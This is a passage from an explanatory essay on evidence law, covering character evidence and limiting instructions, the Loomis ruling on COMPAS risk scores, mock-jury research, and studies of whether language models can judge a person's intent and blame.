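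It's hard to disagree with him in a case that evenly balanced. But Ms Hale's benefits hearing isn't a criminal trial either, and there the state has the files. A hearing officer who learned about the housing programme could give it too much weight, just as a juror could. The size of the penalty affects how much that risk matters, but not whether it exists.

England has gone further than Goode proposes, and in criminal cases. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, evidence of a defendant's bad character can be admitted on any of seven grounds. One is that the evidence bears on an important matter in dispute between prosecution and defence, which expressly includes whether the defendant has a propensity to commit offences of the kind charged. Rule 404 forbids inferring guilt from such a propensity. A judge must refuse the evidence if it would make the proceedings too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005)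 the Court of Appeal told judges to ask whether the record establishes a propensity, whether that propensity makes guilt more likely, and whether it would be just to rely on it. One old conviction will often not be enough, unless it shows unusual behaviour such as starting fires. The court also warned prosecutors against using a record to strengthen a weak case.

### Why sentencing and bail are different

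Once a trial has settled what happened, the judge must decide what to do with the person convicted, and American judges have long openly considered character in that decision. In 1949, a year after *Michelson*, the Supreme Court upheld a death sentence that a New York judge had imposed against the jury's recommendation of life. The judge had cited, among other things, some thirty burglaries of which the man had never been convicted. Federal law today puts no limit on the information about a convicted person's background, character and conduct that a sentencing judge may consider.

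A federal judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must also consider the defendant's character, family ties, job and record of appearing in court. Most of the Federal Rules of Evidence, including Rule 404, do not apply to bail or sentencing.

Risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, entered through this gap. Probation and parole departments first used them to plan supervision and treatment. Reformers then wanted them used at sentencing, partly because prison can make low-risk offenders worse by putting them among high-risk ones. By 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment, and several other states had brought the scores into sentencing.

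### The case of Eric Loomis

The leading decision on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped three other charges under an agreement that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

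The background report for the judge included an assessment from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe had designed for prison and probation departments. It rated Loomis's risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending on a scale of one to ten, and all three ratings were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison, but the prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge told Loomis that the assessment marked him as "high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

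Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and a defence expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was the wrong tool for decisions about prison. Thompson pointed out that the judge did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own view and would have passed the same sentence without them.

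The first of Loomis's three arguments on appeal was that he could not test the score's accuracy, because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers used to calculate the score, which included twelve earlier arrests, and dispute the result. That is a partial remedy, because Loomis could correct a wrong answer but could not argue that the program gave a correct one too much weight.

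He also objected that the score described a group, though he was entitled to an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but not if it was one consideration among many. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The court held that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, since men reoffend more often, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

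Loomis lost, but the court restricted how judges may use risk scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether he can be safely supervised outside prison. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its designers did not intend it for sentencing.

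The court barred the use of scores to set the severity of a sentence because severity depends largely on what the offender deserves for what he did, and a forecast of what he may do next has no bearing on that. The ban on using scores to decide whether someone goes to prison is harder to apply, because the court also allowed judges to use a score to divert "low-risk prison-bound offenders" to something other than prison. That use also determines who goes to prison, since an offender whose score is slightly too high to qualify will be sent there.

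It is also hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Loomis's judge had listed the score among his reasons for refusing probation, but the court accepted, largely on his own later account, that he had given it little or no weight. He described the score as corroboration, but COMPAS works mostly from criminal history, which he had already weighed, so he was counting much of the same record twice. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also concurred, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had earlier turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

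### How a score is made

Despite the label "AI", most of these tools are simple. Their designers collect the records of several thousand past defendants, including age, earlier arrests, missed court dates, and whether the police arrested each person again within, say, two years. A statistical method then weights the other items so that their total best separates the people who were rearrested from those who were not. A new defendant's score is the weighted total of her own details, so it is a group statistic about how often people with similar details were rearrested.

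The Public Safety Assessment, a common tool for bail decisions, uses nine factors, and its designers appear to have rounded the weights to whole numbers so that staff could add them easily. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it uses a similar weighted sum. The only criminal-justice agency they found that used a more advanced machine-learning system was Pennsylvania's parole board. Such methods do best with rich material such as images or text, whereas a criminal record can be reduced to a few numbers.

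Someone must then decide which scores count as "high risk". A low threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of those who will not. No statistic can settle where to set it, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a reoffender compared with wrongly flagging someone, which is a question of values.

### What "accurate" means

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and that a tool flags 60% of those 200 as high risk and wrongly flags 30% of the other 800.

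| | Will reoffend | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 560 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 360 people the tool flags, 120 reoffend, so a judge who reads "high risk" as "will probably do it again" is wrong about two in three of them. The flag is still informative, since only one in eight of the people it doesn't flag reoffends. The share of flagged people who reoffend depends heavily on how common reoffending is. If only 5% of defendants went on to commit the crime, as may happen with serious violence, the same tool would be right about fewer than one flagged person in ten.

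The tool sorts 680 of the 1,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 68%. A tool that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate. Researchers therefore prefer to measure the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss, 1 for a perfect tool and 0.65 for the tool in the table.

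Real tools perform similarly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six pretrial instruments had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, meaning they ranked such a pair correctly 64 to 73 times in 100. For nine instruments used in sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, which suggests that some of the extreme results came from small samples.

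The AUC measures only how well a score ranks people by risk. It can't show whether people with a stated 40% risk reoffend 40% of the time, which is what a judge would most like to know, and very few studies report this. Most studies also measure reoffending by rearrests or new convictions, because nobody can count crimes the police never hear about. If the police patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents will look riskier even if they behave no differently.

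In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Part of the difficulty is arithmetical. Suppose the tool in the table is used, with the same error rates, on a second group of 1,000, of whom 40% reoffend. It flags 240 of the 400 who reoffend and 180 of the 600 who do not. Of those flagged, 57% reoffend, against 33% in the first group, so the same label implies a different risk for each group. Adjusting the tool until the label means the same for both would make the error rates unequal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that no tool can equalise both unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the circumstances are otherwise highly unusual.

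An imperfect score might still be more accurate than a judge, but the evidence is mixed. One study of bail decisions in the review estimated that following a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges did worst with the riskiest defendants, often releasing them when the current charge was minor. Another study found that the Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges did and was needlessly harsh.

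### Is a score evidence of character?

Simon-Kerr points out that the Federal Rules never define character, so their text does not settle whether a risk score is a judgment of character. Anderson (2012), in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposed a two-part test for character, based on propensity and a moral element.

A risk score clearly meets the first part. It uses past arrests and failures on probation, the kind of acts Rule 404(b) covers, to estimate a person's tendency to offend. The Wisconsin court quoted the Indiana supreme court's statement that such tools help a judge to weigh a defendant's "character and attitudes". In England, the 2003 Act defines bad character to include a disposition towards misconduct, and a high score for violence seems very close to a report of such a disposition.

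It is more doubtful that a risk score is a moral judgment. Being nineteen or unemployed is not a moral failing, but either can raise a score. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. Thompson compared COMPAS to the tables that insurers use for drivers, and people don't generally see a high premium as a criticism of a young man's character. Still, some legislators have banned crime predictions based on personality alone.

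A stronger argument for treating scores differently is that they concern the future. Rule 404 forbids using character to prove that someone acted in a certain way on a particular occasion, and a bail judge who reads a score isn't deciding whether anything happened. The judge still reasons from the sort of person the defendant is to what the defendant will do, but there is no other way to make a forecast, and the law requires the judge to make one. At that stage, the objection to a score has to be that it is inaccurate or unfair.

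The argument fails when someone uses the score to decide what happened. At Ms Hale's trial, a fraud score could help the prosecutor only through the propensity inference, so Rule 404 should keep it out, whether or not anyone calls it a judgment of character. The score would also be poor evidence, because a one-in-three chance that a person will commit some offence within two years is of very little help in deciding whether she lied on one particular form.

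A benefits agency may well have a risk score on file, because it needs some way to choose whom to investigate. If the hearing officer still sees "fraud risk: high" on the screen when opening Ms Hale's case, a forecast becomes evidence about what she has already done, and hearings of this kind usually follow looser rules of evidence than trials do. Even a good tool's score would be nearly worthless as evidence. If the agency investigates only people with high scores, every claimant who reaches a hearing has one, including those who made an honest mistake.

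## Do these limits change what juries decide?

Both restrictions rest partly on guesses about how jurors think. Congress assumed that an expert's conclusion about a defendant's sanity would confuse them. Judges who admit a past conviction for one purpose assume that jurors can avoid using it for another. Psychologists have tested both ideas on mock jurors, who read, hear or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict. The two limits need separate tests because a ban on an expert's conclusion withholds one sentence from jurors who have heard everything leading up to it, while a limiting instruction asks jurors not to use something they already know.

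### When the expert stops short

In *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, Fulero and Finkel (1991) gave each mock juror one of ten versions of an insanity case. In nine versions, experts testified for the defence, the prosecution or both, and their testimony stopped at a diagnosis, a penultimate opinion or an opinion on the ultimate issue. The tenth had no expert testimony. How far the experts went made no difference to the pattern of verdicts.

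There was evidence that the jurors supplied the missing part themselves, either by inferring a stronger opinion than the expert had given or by wrongly remembering hearing one. Suppose a psychologist tells the jury at Ms Hale's trial that she has a reading disorder, but says nothing about the forms. The jurors know that the defence called the psychologist, and they can guess that it thinks the disorder is relevant to the forms.

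How the jurors interpreted the case predicted their verdicts. Fulero and Finkel's measures of these interpretations accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in verdicts, and the level of expert testimony did not significantly change that.

The experiment divided its participants among ten versions, so it could have missed a modest effect. The evidence about inference and memory is firmer because it records something the jurors did, but it comes from a single insanity case. Jurors may feel entitled to decide for themselves whether a mentally ill man deserves blame, whatever the experts conclude, yet defer to a drug agent on what couriers know. Testing that would require a case about what the defendant knew.

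Two years earlier, Rogers and Ewing (1989) had predicted in *Ultimate Opinion Prescriptions* that barring these opinions would not achieve its aims. They called the reform a "cosmetic fix" and argued that it distracted from more serious problems in how experts evaluate insanity. The experiment supports their prediction, but it also weakens the case for repealing the rule, because if the final opinion adds nothing, a defendant loses little when a judge excludes it.

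Records of real acquittals can't settle whether these limits change verdicts. Besides limiting expert testimony and narrowing the insanity defence, the 1984 Act made defendants prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence, abolished a lesser defence called diminished capacity, and created a special verdict that leads to a hearing on confinement, according to the Department of Justice's *634. Insanity Defense Reform Act of 1984*. If insanity acquittals fell after 1984, any of these changes might be the cause, or defendants might have stopped trying the plea. Insanity acquittals are also rare, at about one case in 450 in the eight-state survey described earlier.

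One of the other changes, to the burden of proof, may well have had an effect of its own. In *Changes Implemented Pursuant to the Insanity Defense Reform Act*, Dring (1993) showed 134 students a videotaped insanity trial, modelled on a real one, and had them deliberate under instructions that varied who had to prove sanity or insanity and how strictly. The juries' verdicts did not differ significantly. But when the prosecution had to prove sanity beyond reasonable doubt, as it did at Hinckley's trial, more individual students favoured an insanity acquittal after deliberating. There were at most a few dozen juries, which may be why this difference did not show up in their verdicts. Many students also misunderstood the instructions, especially on who had to prove what.

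### What a criminal record does to a verdict

Rule 404 mostly works by keeping a defendant's past from the jury, so it matters how much that past hurts the defendant when jurors do hear it. Schmittat (2022), in *Prior Conviction Evidence*, reviewed 28 experiments, or parts of experiments, and found that a known record made conviction more likely in some and less likely in others. Devine and Caughlin had earlier pooled 19 samples and found an average correlation of 0.12 between a known record and a guilty verdict. That is roughly what one would see if juries convicted 56% of defendants whose records they knew and 44% of the others. This modest effect is much smaller than Justice Jackson's remark in *Michelson* suggests.

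The effect of a criminal record varies widely with the kind of record. A past conviction for the same sort of crime usually hurts a defendant more than one for something else. In a study by Sally Lloyd-Bostock that varied both the type of past crime and its date, a recent conviction for a similar offence raised ratings of guilt. After the jurors had discussed the case, a recent conviction for a different offence lowered the ratings below those for a defendant with no record. Jurors may believe that criminals specialise, so that a known burglar is unlikely to commit arson. The exception was a conviction for indecently assaulting a child, which hurt the defendant whatever the new charge.

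Records also seem to change how jurors read the rest of the evidence. In an English experiment by Cowley and Colyer, participants considered the killing of a small child by a blow from either a right-handed or a left-handed person. They chose "guilty" more often than "not guilty" or "cannot decide" only if the defendant had a conviction for abusing a child and was left-handed, like the killer. Left-handedness is a weak clue, since about one person in ten shares it, but the record made it look like confirmation. The same participants thought of fewer innocent explanations. If jurors at Ms Hale's trial learned of the housing case, they might likewise stop looking for an ordinary reason why her figures matched her take-home pay.

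Excluding a defendant's record doesn't stop jurors from assuming he has one. When Lloyd-Bostock's mock jurors heard nothing about the defendant's past, about 60% assumed he had at least one conviction, reasoning that his lawyer would otherwise have mentioned his clean record. In a later study, half of a group of lay magistrates, the unpaid judges who hear minor criminal cases in England, assumed the same. Like Fulero and Finkel's jurors, they assumed whatever seemed most likely when they were told nothing. Many experiments therefore understate the harm of a record, because they compare jurors who know about one with jurors who suspect one.

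There is less evidence from real trials. Eisenberg and Hans studied more than 300 American criminal trials and found that jurors who knew of a defendant's record convicted more often only when the other evidence was weak. Schmittat did not find this pattern across the experiments, some of which used finely balanced cases and still showed no effect. Defendants with records also differ from those without in other ways, so the trial data can't prove that the records caused the convictions. But if the pattern holds, a record does the most damage in cases where a wrongful conviction is most likely.

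### Telling jurors to ignore what they know

American courts presume that jurors follow instructions about evidence, but few judges seem to believe it. Justice Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew this presumption to be "unmitigated fiction", and Learned Hand thought such instructions required a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

Wissler and Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, tested the most common instruction about criminal records, which tells jurors to use a testifying defendant's past convictions only to decide whether to believe him. They asked 160 adults to judge a murder or car theft case in which the defendant had no record, or a past conviction for the same crime, a different crime or perjury. The record did not affect how credible participants found him, and they rated him the least credible witness in every version. Despite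 the instruction, it did affect convictions, which were most common when the earlier crime matched the charge and least common when he had no record.

A decade later Greene and Dodge gave 105 members of the public a written summary of a bank robbery trial. Those who read that the defendant had an earlier conviction for a home break-in convicted him more often, and a limiting instruction made no significant difference. Sklansky, who defends such instructions in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), points out that this one told jurors to consider the earlier crime only as far as it helped identify the robber. A juror could obey it and still reason that a man who breaks into houses probably robs banks. The instruction limited what jurors could use the conviction to prove but not how they reasoned from it, which is the same mistake judges make when they commit the permitted-purpose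 fallacy.

*Convictions Based on Character* (Cicchini and White, 2018) compared two ways of proving that the defendant was the person involved. All 249 mock jurors read the same case summary. One group was also told that the two sides agreed that if anyone had committed a crime, it was the defendant. The other group was instead told of his conviction for a somewhat similar crime and warned not to treat it as evidence of character.

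| What jurors learned about identity | Warning given | Share who convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive proof, by agreement | None needed | 33.1% |
| A somewhat similar past conviction | Yes | 48.0% |
| The same past conviction | No | Not tested |

The second group convicted more often, and its members were more confident, even though it had weaker proof of identity and just as much doubt about whether there had been a crime. The most likely explanation is that jurors drew the inference the judge had forbidden, though a defendant who openly concedes that he was there may also strike them as more candid. With about 125 people in each group, the true difference in conviction rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 percentage points.

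Cicchini and White's conclusion that warnings of this kind are not effective goes too far, because their experiment had no group that heard about the conviction without a warning, as the last row of the table shows. If such jurors would have convicted 60% of the time, the warning removed almost half of the harm. If they would have convicted 48% of the time, as the warned jurors did, it did nothing. Sklansky finds the same gap in several older experiments, including Wissler and Saks's, and likens it to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill. Such a test can show that the drug is not a complete cure, but not whether the patients would have been worse without it.

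### Does the instruction do anything at all?

In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Most of these concerned instructions to disregard evidence entirely, which judges give when jurors have heard something inadmissible. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and an instruction to ignore it did not fully remove the effect. The remaining effect was small but "quite robust".

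Lawyers on opposite sides cite these numbers. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, adapted from a court brief, presents them as proof that instructions fail. The brief even quotes Sklansky's line that instructions "do not work" as if it were his opinion, though he wrote it to introduce the belief he was attacking. He concludes from the same figures that instructions work, but imperfectly. His reading fits the numbers better, since a small remaining effect does not mean that instructions made no improvement. But the brief's argument is stronger on the narrower point it set out to make.

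In a recorded police interview, a detective says, "We're quite confident we have the right person here." The usual remedy is to play the tape and tell jurors to use the detective's words only to understand the suspect's answers. The lawyers wanted courts to cut those words from the tape instead. An investigator's statement that the suspect is guilty is very close to "she knowingly lied", and hearing it does almost nothing to help jurors understand the answers.

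When two people stand trial together and one has made a confession that names the other, the Supreme Court already refuses to trust jurors to follow an instruction to use it only against the one who confessed.

How well an instruction to disregard evidence works depends partly on the reason the judge gives. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors complied better when they heard a reason such as unreliability, and worse when they heard none or learned that the police had obtained the evidence illegally. Pickel (1995), in *Inducing Jurors to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, had students listen to an enactment of a theft trial in which the judge excluded either hearsay (a second-hand report of what someone said) or a past conviction. The students ignored the conviction when the judge simply excluded it, but not when the judge also explained the legal basis for doing so. Explaining the exclusion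 of hearsay did not have this effect.

A further experiment by Pickel suggested that students held different views about the fairness of using each kind of evidence. People seem to accept that rumour is unreliable. But many think a criminal record is a good guide to guilt, and explaining why the law rejects this view prompts them to argue.

The type of evidence also matters. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) reported that jurors could ignore inadmissible evidence if it was neutral but not if it was unusual. A dull payroll figure is easier to set aside than a vivid one-line verdict on someone's honesty.

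### How much the experiments can bear

Many of the participants were students, who knew that nobody would go to prison. Sklansky thinks this matters less than lawyers suppose, because comparisons of mock and real jurors have found no large and consistent differences in how they reason. The brevity of the materials is a bigger worry. Wissler and Saks's participants read two pages. Honess and Mathews showed members of the public an almost two-hour re-enactment of a real trial, and found that a defendant's past conviction had no effect on confidence in his guilt. Of 60 participants, 24 brought up the conviction, and ten of those sympathised with him or thought it unfair to mention it. A past crime may stand out more in a twenty-sentence summary than in a real trial, where it is one sentence among thousands. But past convictions did have an effect in studies that used other long recordings, so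 length can't be the whole explanation.

Most studies also left out deliberation. When researchers let jurors talk, the jurors remind one another to ignore excluded evidence. In an experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer, an instruction to disregard improper police testimony worked completely for juries that deliberated but only partly for people who decided alone. Among those who deliberated, the instruction changed verdicts without changing private beliefs about guilt. That satisfies the legal requirement, which is for a verdict based on the admissible evidence, and courts have no way to correct what jurors privately think.

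Deliberation does not always help. Hans and Doob found in 1976 that hearing of a single past conviction made little difference to people deciding individually. Of those who heard of one, 45% convicted, against 40% of those who did not. Among groups of four, 40% of those that knew of the conviction found the defendant guilty, and none of the others did. The study had few groups, so either result might not recur. An official deciding alone, as in Ms Hale's benefits hearing, has nobody to remind her of the limits.

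The most serious weakness of these experiments is their small size. Schmittat estimates that an experiment needs about 213 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average effect of past convictions. Most experiments used between 10 and 30. By the same arithmetic, a study with 30 in each group has only about one chance in four of detecting that effect, so a result of "no significant effect" is weak evidence that there is none. This applies both to findings that records do no harm and to findings that instructions do not help. Small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance.

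Unpublished results may also bias the evidence. Sklansky suspects that psychologists in this field have enjoyed proving the courts wrong and have neglected results that go the other way. His best example is an early project at the London School of Economics, which found that a past conviction increased guilty verdicts only if the crime was similar, and that an instruction then removed the effect entirely. Later writers repeatedly understated this finding or reported that the project had found nothing. Sklansky does not estimate how much such habits have biased the published results as a whole.

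### People with legal training

In much of continental Europe, judges decide guilt with the defendant's record in front of them, though the law expects them to use it only for the sentence. A hearing officer who opens a claimant's whole file is in a similar position. Sklansky notes that researchers have tested judges' ability to disregard evidence far less often than jurors'. Schmittat's review includes an American experiment by Ruback and Vardaman with 246 people who worked in juvenile justice, 67 of them judges. They dealt more severely with young defendants who had several past convictions than with those who had none, both when ruling on the case and when deciding what should happen to the defendant afterwards. Four other experiments used law students in place of legal experts.

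In Switzerland, Margit Oswald found no statistically significant difference between law students who learned of a similar past conviction and those who did not. The students who learned of one gave about 20% more guilty verdicts than those whose file stated that the defendant had a clean record, but the study was too small to show whether that was chance. Unlike most researchers, she had checked that the students remembered the record correctly.

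Schmittat and her colleagues ran two studies in Austria. In the first, 216 current and former law students considered the case of a man police had found in a car park where someone had been stealing car radios. His own car had been broken into, but four radios were hidden under its bonnet. Students who learned that he had several convictions for stealing car radios were more willing to charge and convict him. In the second, 315 law students read a police report about an armed robbery. A suspect's convictions for a minor knife assault and for shoplifting made no difference to their judgments.

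The radio thief's history made sense of an otherwise baffling scene, whereas the shoplifting did not help the students understand a robbery. Even people who know the rule may therefore break it when the record helps explain what happened. The second study was also large enough to make its null result informative. But students are not judges, and none of these experiments gives much reason to think that legal training makes people immune to the influence of a record.

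### What a rule can do if verdicts stay the same

Mock-jury experiments change only the sentence or fact under test. In a real trial, a lawyer who knows that an expert may not say "she knew" has to prepare something else. The lawyer might ask for the observations behind the opinion, which the other side can then attack one at a time, or look for a phrase that carries the same message. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* treats such evasion as the normal result of the 1984 exception. Experiments in which the researcher writes the expert's lines can't show which response is more common.

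Some rules of evidence are also meant to affect how people behave outside the courtroom. Sklansky mentions the theory that the ban on character evidence helps deter crime, because it makes a trial depend on evidence that a person can avoid creating by not committing the new crime. For that purpose, a rule need only make past misdeeds less useful to prosecutors, even if some jurors still consider them. But Sklansky doubts that many people there know or care what the rules of evidence are.

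The limit on experts may also protect the experts. In *The Psychiatrist's Guide to Right and Wrong*, Goldstein recounts the American Psychiatric Association's argument that psychiatrists who answer legal questions undermine public confidence in their profession. Preserving that confidence would be a benefit even if the limit changed no verdicts, but the benefit would go to psychiatry, and a defendant may wonder why she should give up helpful testimony for it.

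The clearest benefit is to appeal courts. A jury gives no reasons, so a higher court can't tell whether the jurors leaned too heavily on a psychiatrist, but it can check the transcript for statements that the rule forbids. Trial judges can also enforce the rule before the jury hears the testimony, and they still do. *Expert Witness Testimony on the Ultimate Issue* (Lesch and Marett, 2023) describes a federal insanity trial in which the law kept out an expert's opinion on whether the defendant had known that the act was wrong. But an appeal court that finds a breach will often let the conviction stand because it considers the other evidence strong enough. A transcript also records only what the expert said, and Fulero and Finkel's jurors remembered opinions that no expert had given.

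## Can AI tell what a person intended, or how much they are to blame?

Psychologists who test jurors can change one sentence in an invented trial and count how many verdicts change. Testing whether an AI's statement about a defendant's mind is true is much harder, because nobody has the right answer to check it against. Payroll records show what Ms Hale earned, but nothing shows what she took the word "earnings" to mean. Diaz confessed after her trial, but researchers cannot rely on confessions, some of which are false.

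Researchers therefore test AI against substitutes for the truth. Some write a mental state into an invented story and check whether the model finds it. Others measure how often the model agrees with human judgments. If a story says that John knew the rock would hit the window, there is a right answer, but finding it is close to reading comprehension. Most case files report only what a person did, and a story written that way is realistic but leaves the researcher with no answer to check against.

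In a laboratory study, *Predicting the knowledge-recklessness boundary in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) put volunteers into states of knowledge or recklessness and used machine learning on their brain scans to predict, with high accuracy, which state each was in. This method can't be used to judge Ms Hale, because nobody scanned her brain while she filled in her forms.

### How well people tell the grades apart

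If AI is to be measured against human judgment, it matters how good human judgment is. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) used 150 very short stories in which a man called John causes some harm. The stories covered thirty situations, each in five versions that differed only in the middle sentence, which gave John one of the Model Penal Code's four mental states, or none. In one experiment, 201 members of the public had the legal definitions in front of them and chose the one they thought fitted each story.

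| John's state of mind | How the story signals it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | He wants to cause the harm | 78% |
| Knowing | He is practically certain that it will happen | 50% |
| Reckless | He is aware of a substantial risk and ignores it | 40% |
| Negligent | He acts carelessly, without noticing the risk | 48% |
| Blameless | He causes it despite taking every care | 88% |

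Nine professors of criminal law sorted the same stories with 84% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, so the categories can be learned. But a model that answered exactly as the public did would mislabel half of the knowing acts and more than half of the reckless ones.

Part of the problem was the wording. The definition of recklessness said that a person "consciously disregards" a risk, which may have suggested that a person who acts knowingly does not. When Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) removed that phrase and made other changes in *The Language of Mens Rea*, people recognised recklessness significantly more often. Knowledge and recklessness were still by far the hardest mental states to identify. People also still punished the two alike, so confusion can't be the only reason. They may see little moral difference between being sure of causing harm and taking a serious risk of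 it.

There often is a legal difference, and the agency's case against Ms Hale depends on it. Ginther and Shen, in *Decoding Guilty Minds*, found that lay people could apply the four categories largely as the Code expects, but tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment even where the law requires knowledge. An AI that matched public opinion perfectly would therefore judge some people guilty who are not guilty under the law.

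All of this concerns stories that more or less state what John was thinking. *Modeling guilty minds* gave 212 lay people the harder task of inferring a smuggler's state of mind from his behaviour. The researchers varied six details, such as the type of contraband and whether anyone had offered payment. Only payment, on its own, reliably pushed judgments towards greater guilt. Participants also rated the risk lower, on average, when they decided that the smuggler knew than when they called him reckless. That is odd, because the Code puts knowledge of a result at the top of the same scale. People seem to decide that someone "knew" in some other way, perhaps by recognising a familiar type of case. Their answers are useful as psychology, but they can't show which smugglers knew, because the smugglers are invented and the stories leave it open.

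### Blame, as 2026 models assign it

The broadest recent test of AI on blame uses stories of the more explicit kind. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) put 7,639 questions to 32 language models. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two buildings he believes are empty, but workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model must rate each man's blame as high, medium, low or none, and separately rate his responsibility. Other stories come from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

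The models' answers partly agreed with human judgments, and larger models agreed more. Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it represented facts such as a person acting freely or being able to prevent the harm. When they shifted the activity to strengthen one of these representations, the blame the model assigned generally changed as psychological theory predicts. This is some evidence that the models respond to the kinds of facts that ought to matter, and not just to how bad the outcome was.

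The test is easier than a hearing in two ways. Two psychologists supplied the "correct" answers, and Yu and colleagues dropped the roughly 13% of original questions on which the two disagreed. This removed the cases on which reasonable people differ, where a hearing officer would most want help. The benchmark also counts a person as having foreknowledge whether they knew what would happen or only should have foreseen it. That may be sensible for ordinary blame, but the law separates knowledge from negligence, and Ms Hale could lose her benefits for a year or keep them depending on which applies.

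*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (September 2026) comes closer to the legal categories. The study used GPT-5.4 to simulate jurors whose politics were spread evenly from very conservative to very liberal. Each simulated juror read a case and chose either "not guilty" or one of several charges, which differed in whether they required intent, recklessness or negligence. A legal expert had scored how serious each charge was, so the researchers could measure how far a statement by the defendant moved the verdict. This design cannot show whether the jurors chose the right charge. The researchers also had the model check each verdict against its stated reasons and produce a new verdict if the two didn't match. This makes the data cleaner, but it discards mismatches between verdicts and reasons, which are one of the few kinds of error detectable without knowing the right verdict.

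### Does a bad outcome make an act look intended?

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told visitors to a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a programme to make money. In both versions of the story, the chairman knows that the programme will also affect the environment and does not care either way. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a set of classic experiments rebuilt for testing AI, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally when the side effect was harmful, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally when the side effect was beneficial.

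Philosophers dispute whether this is a mistake or just part of what "intentional" means in everyday speech, but the answer matters less to a court. The chairman's conscious object was profit, so under the Code he harmed the environment knowingly but not purposely. A juror who calls the harm intentional has applied a different test from the legal one.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the same habit in three families of openly available models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They compared pretrained versions, which have learned only to continue text, with finetuned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Each version rated, from 0 to 10, how intentional the side effects were in eighty stories, half with harmful effects and half with good ones. The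 pretrained models gave the two sets similar ratings, while all the finetuned models rated the harmful effects as more intentional. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the activity of a single critical layer in the finetuned models with that of the pretrained version.

These models were small even for 2025, and the result can't be assumed to hold for the flagship systems of late 2026. But the finetuned version is the one that people use, and its makers presumably did not mean to teach it a theory of intention. If ordinary product training can change what a model calls deliberate, a software update could change how an agency's assistant describes claimants without anyone having decided that it should.

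Suppose Ms Hale, late for a shift, had rounded her pay to the nearest hundred, knowing the figure would be slightly wrong and not caring whether it was too high or too low. An adviser with this habit would be more likely to call the error deliberate if it cost the agency money than if it cost her money.

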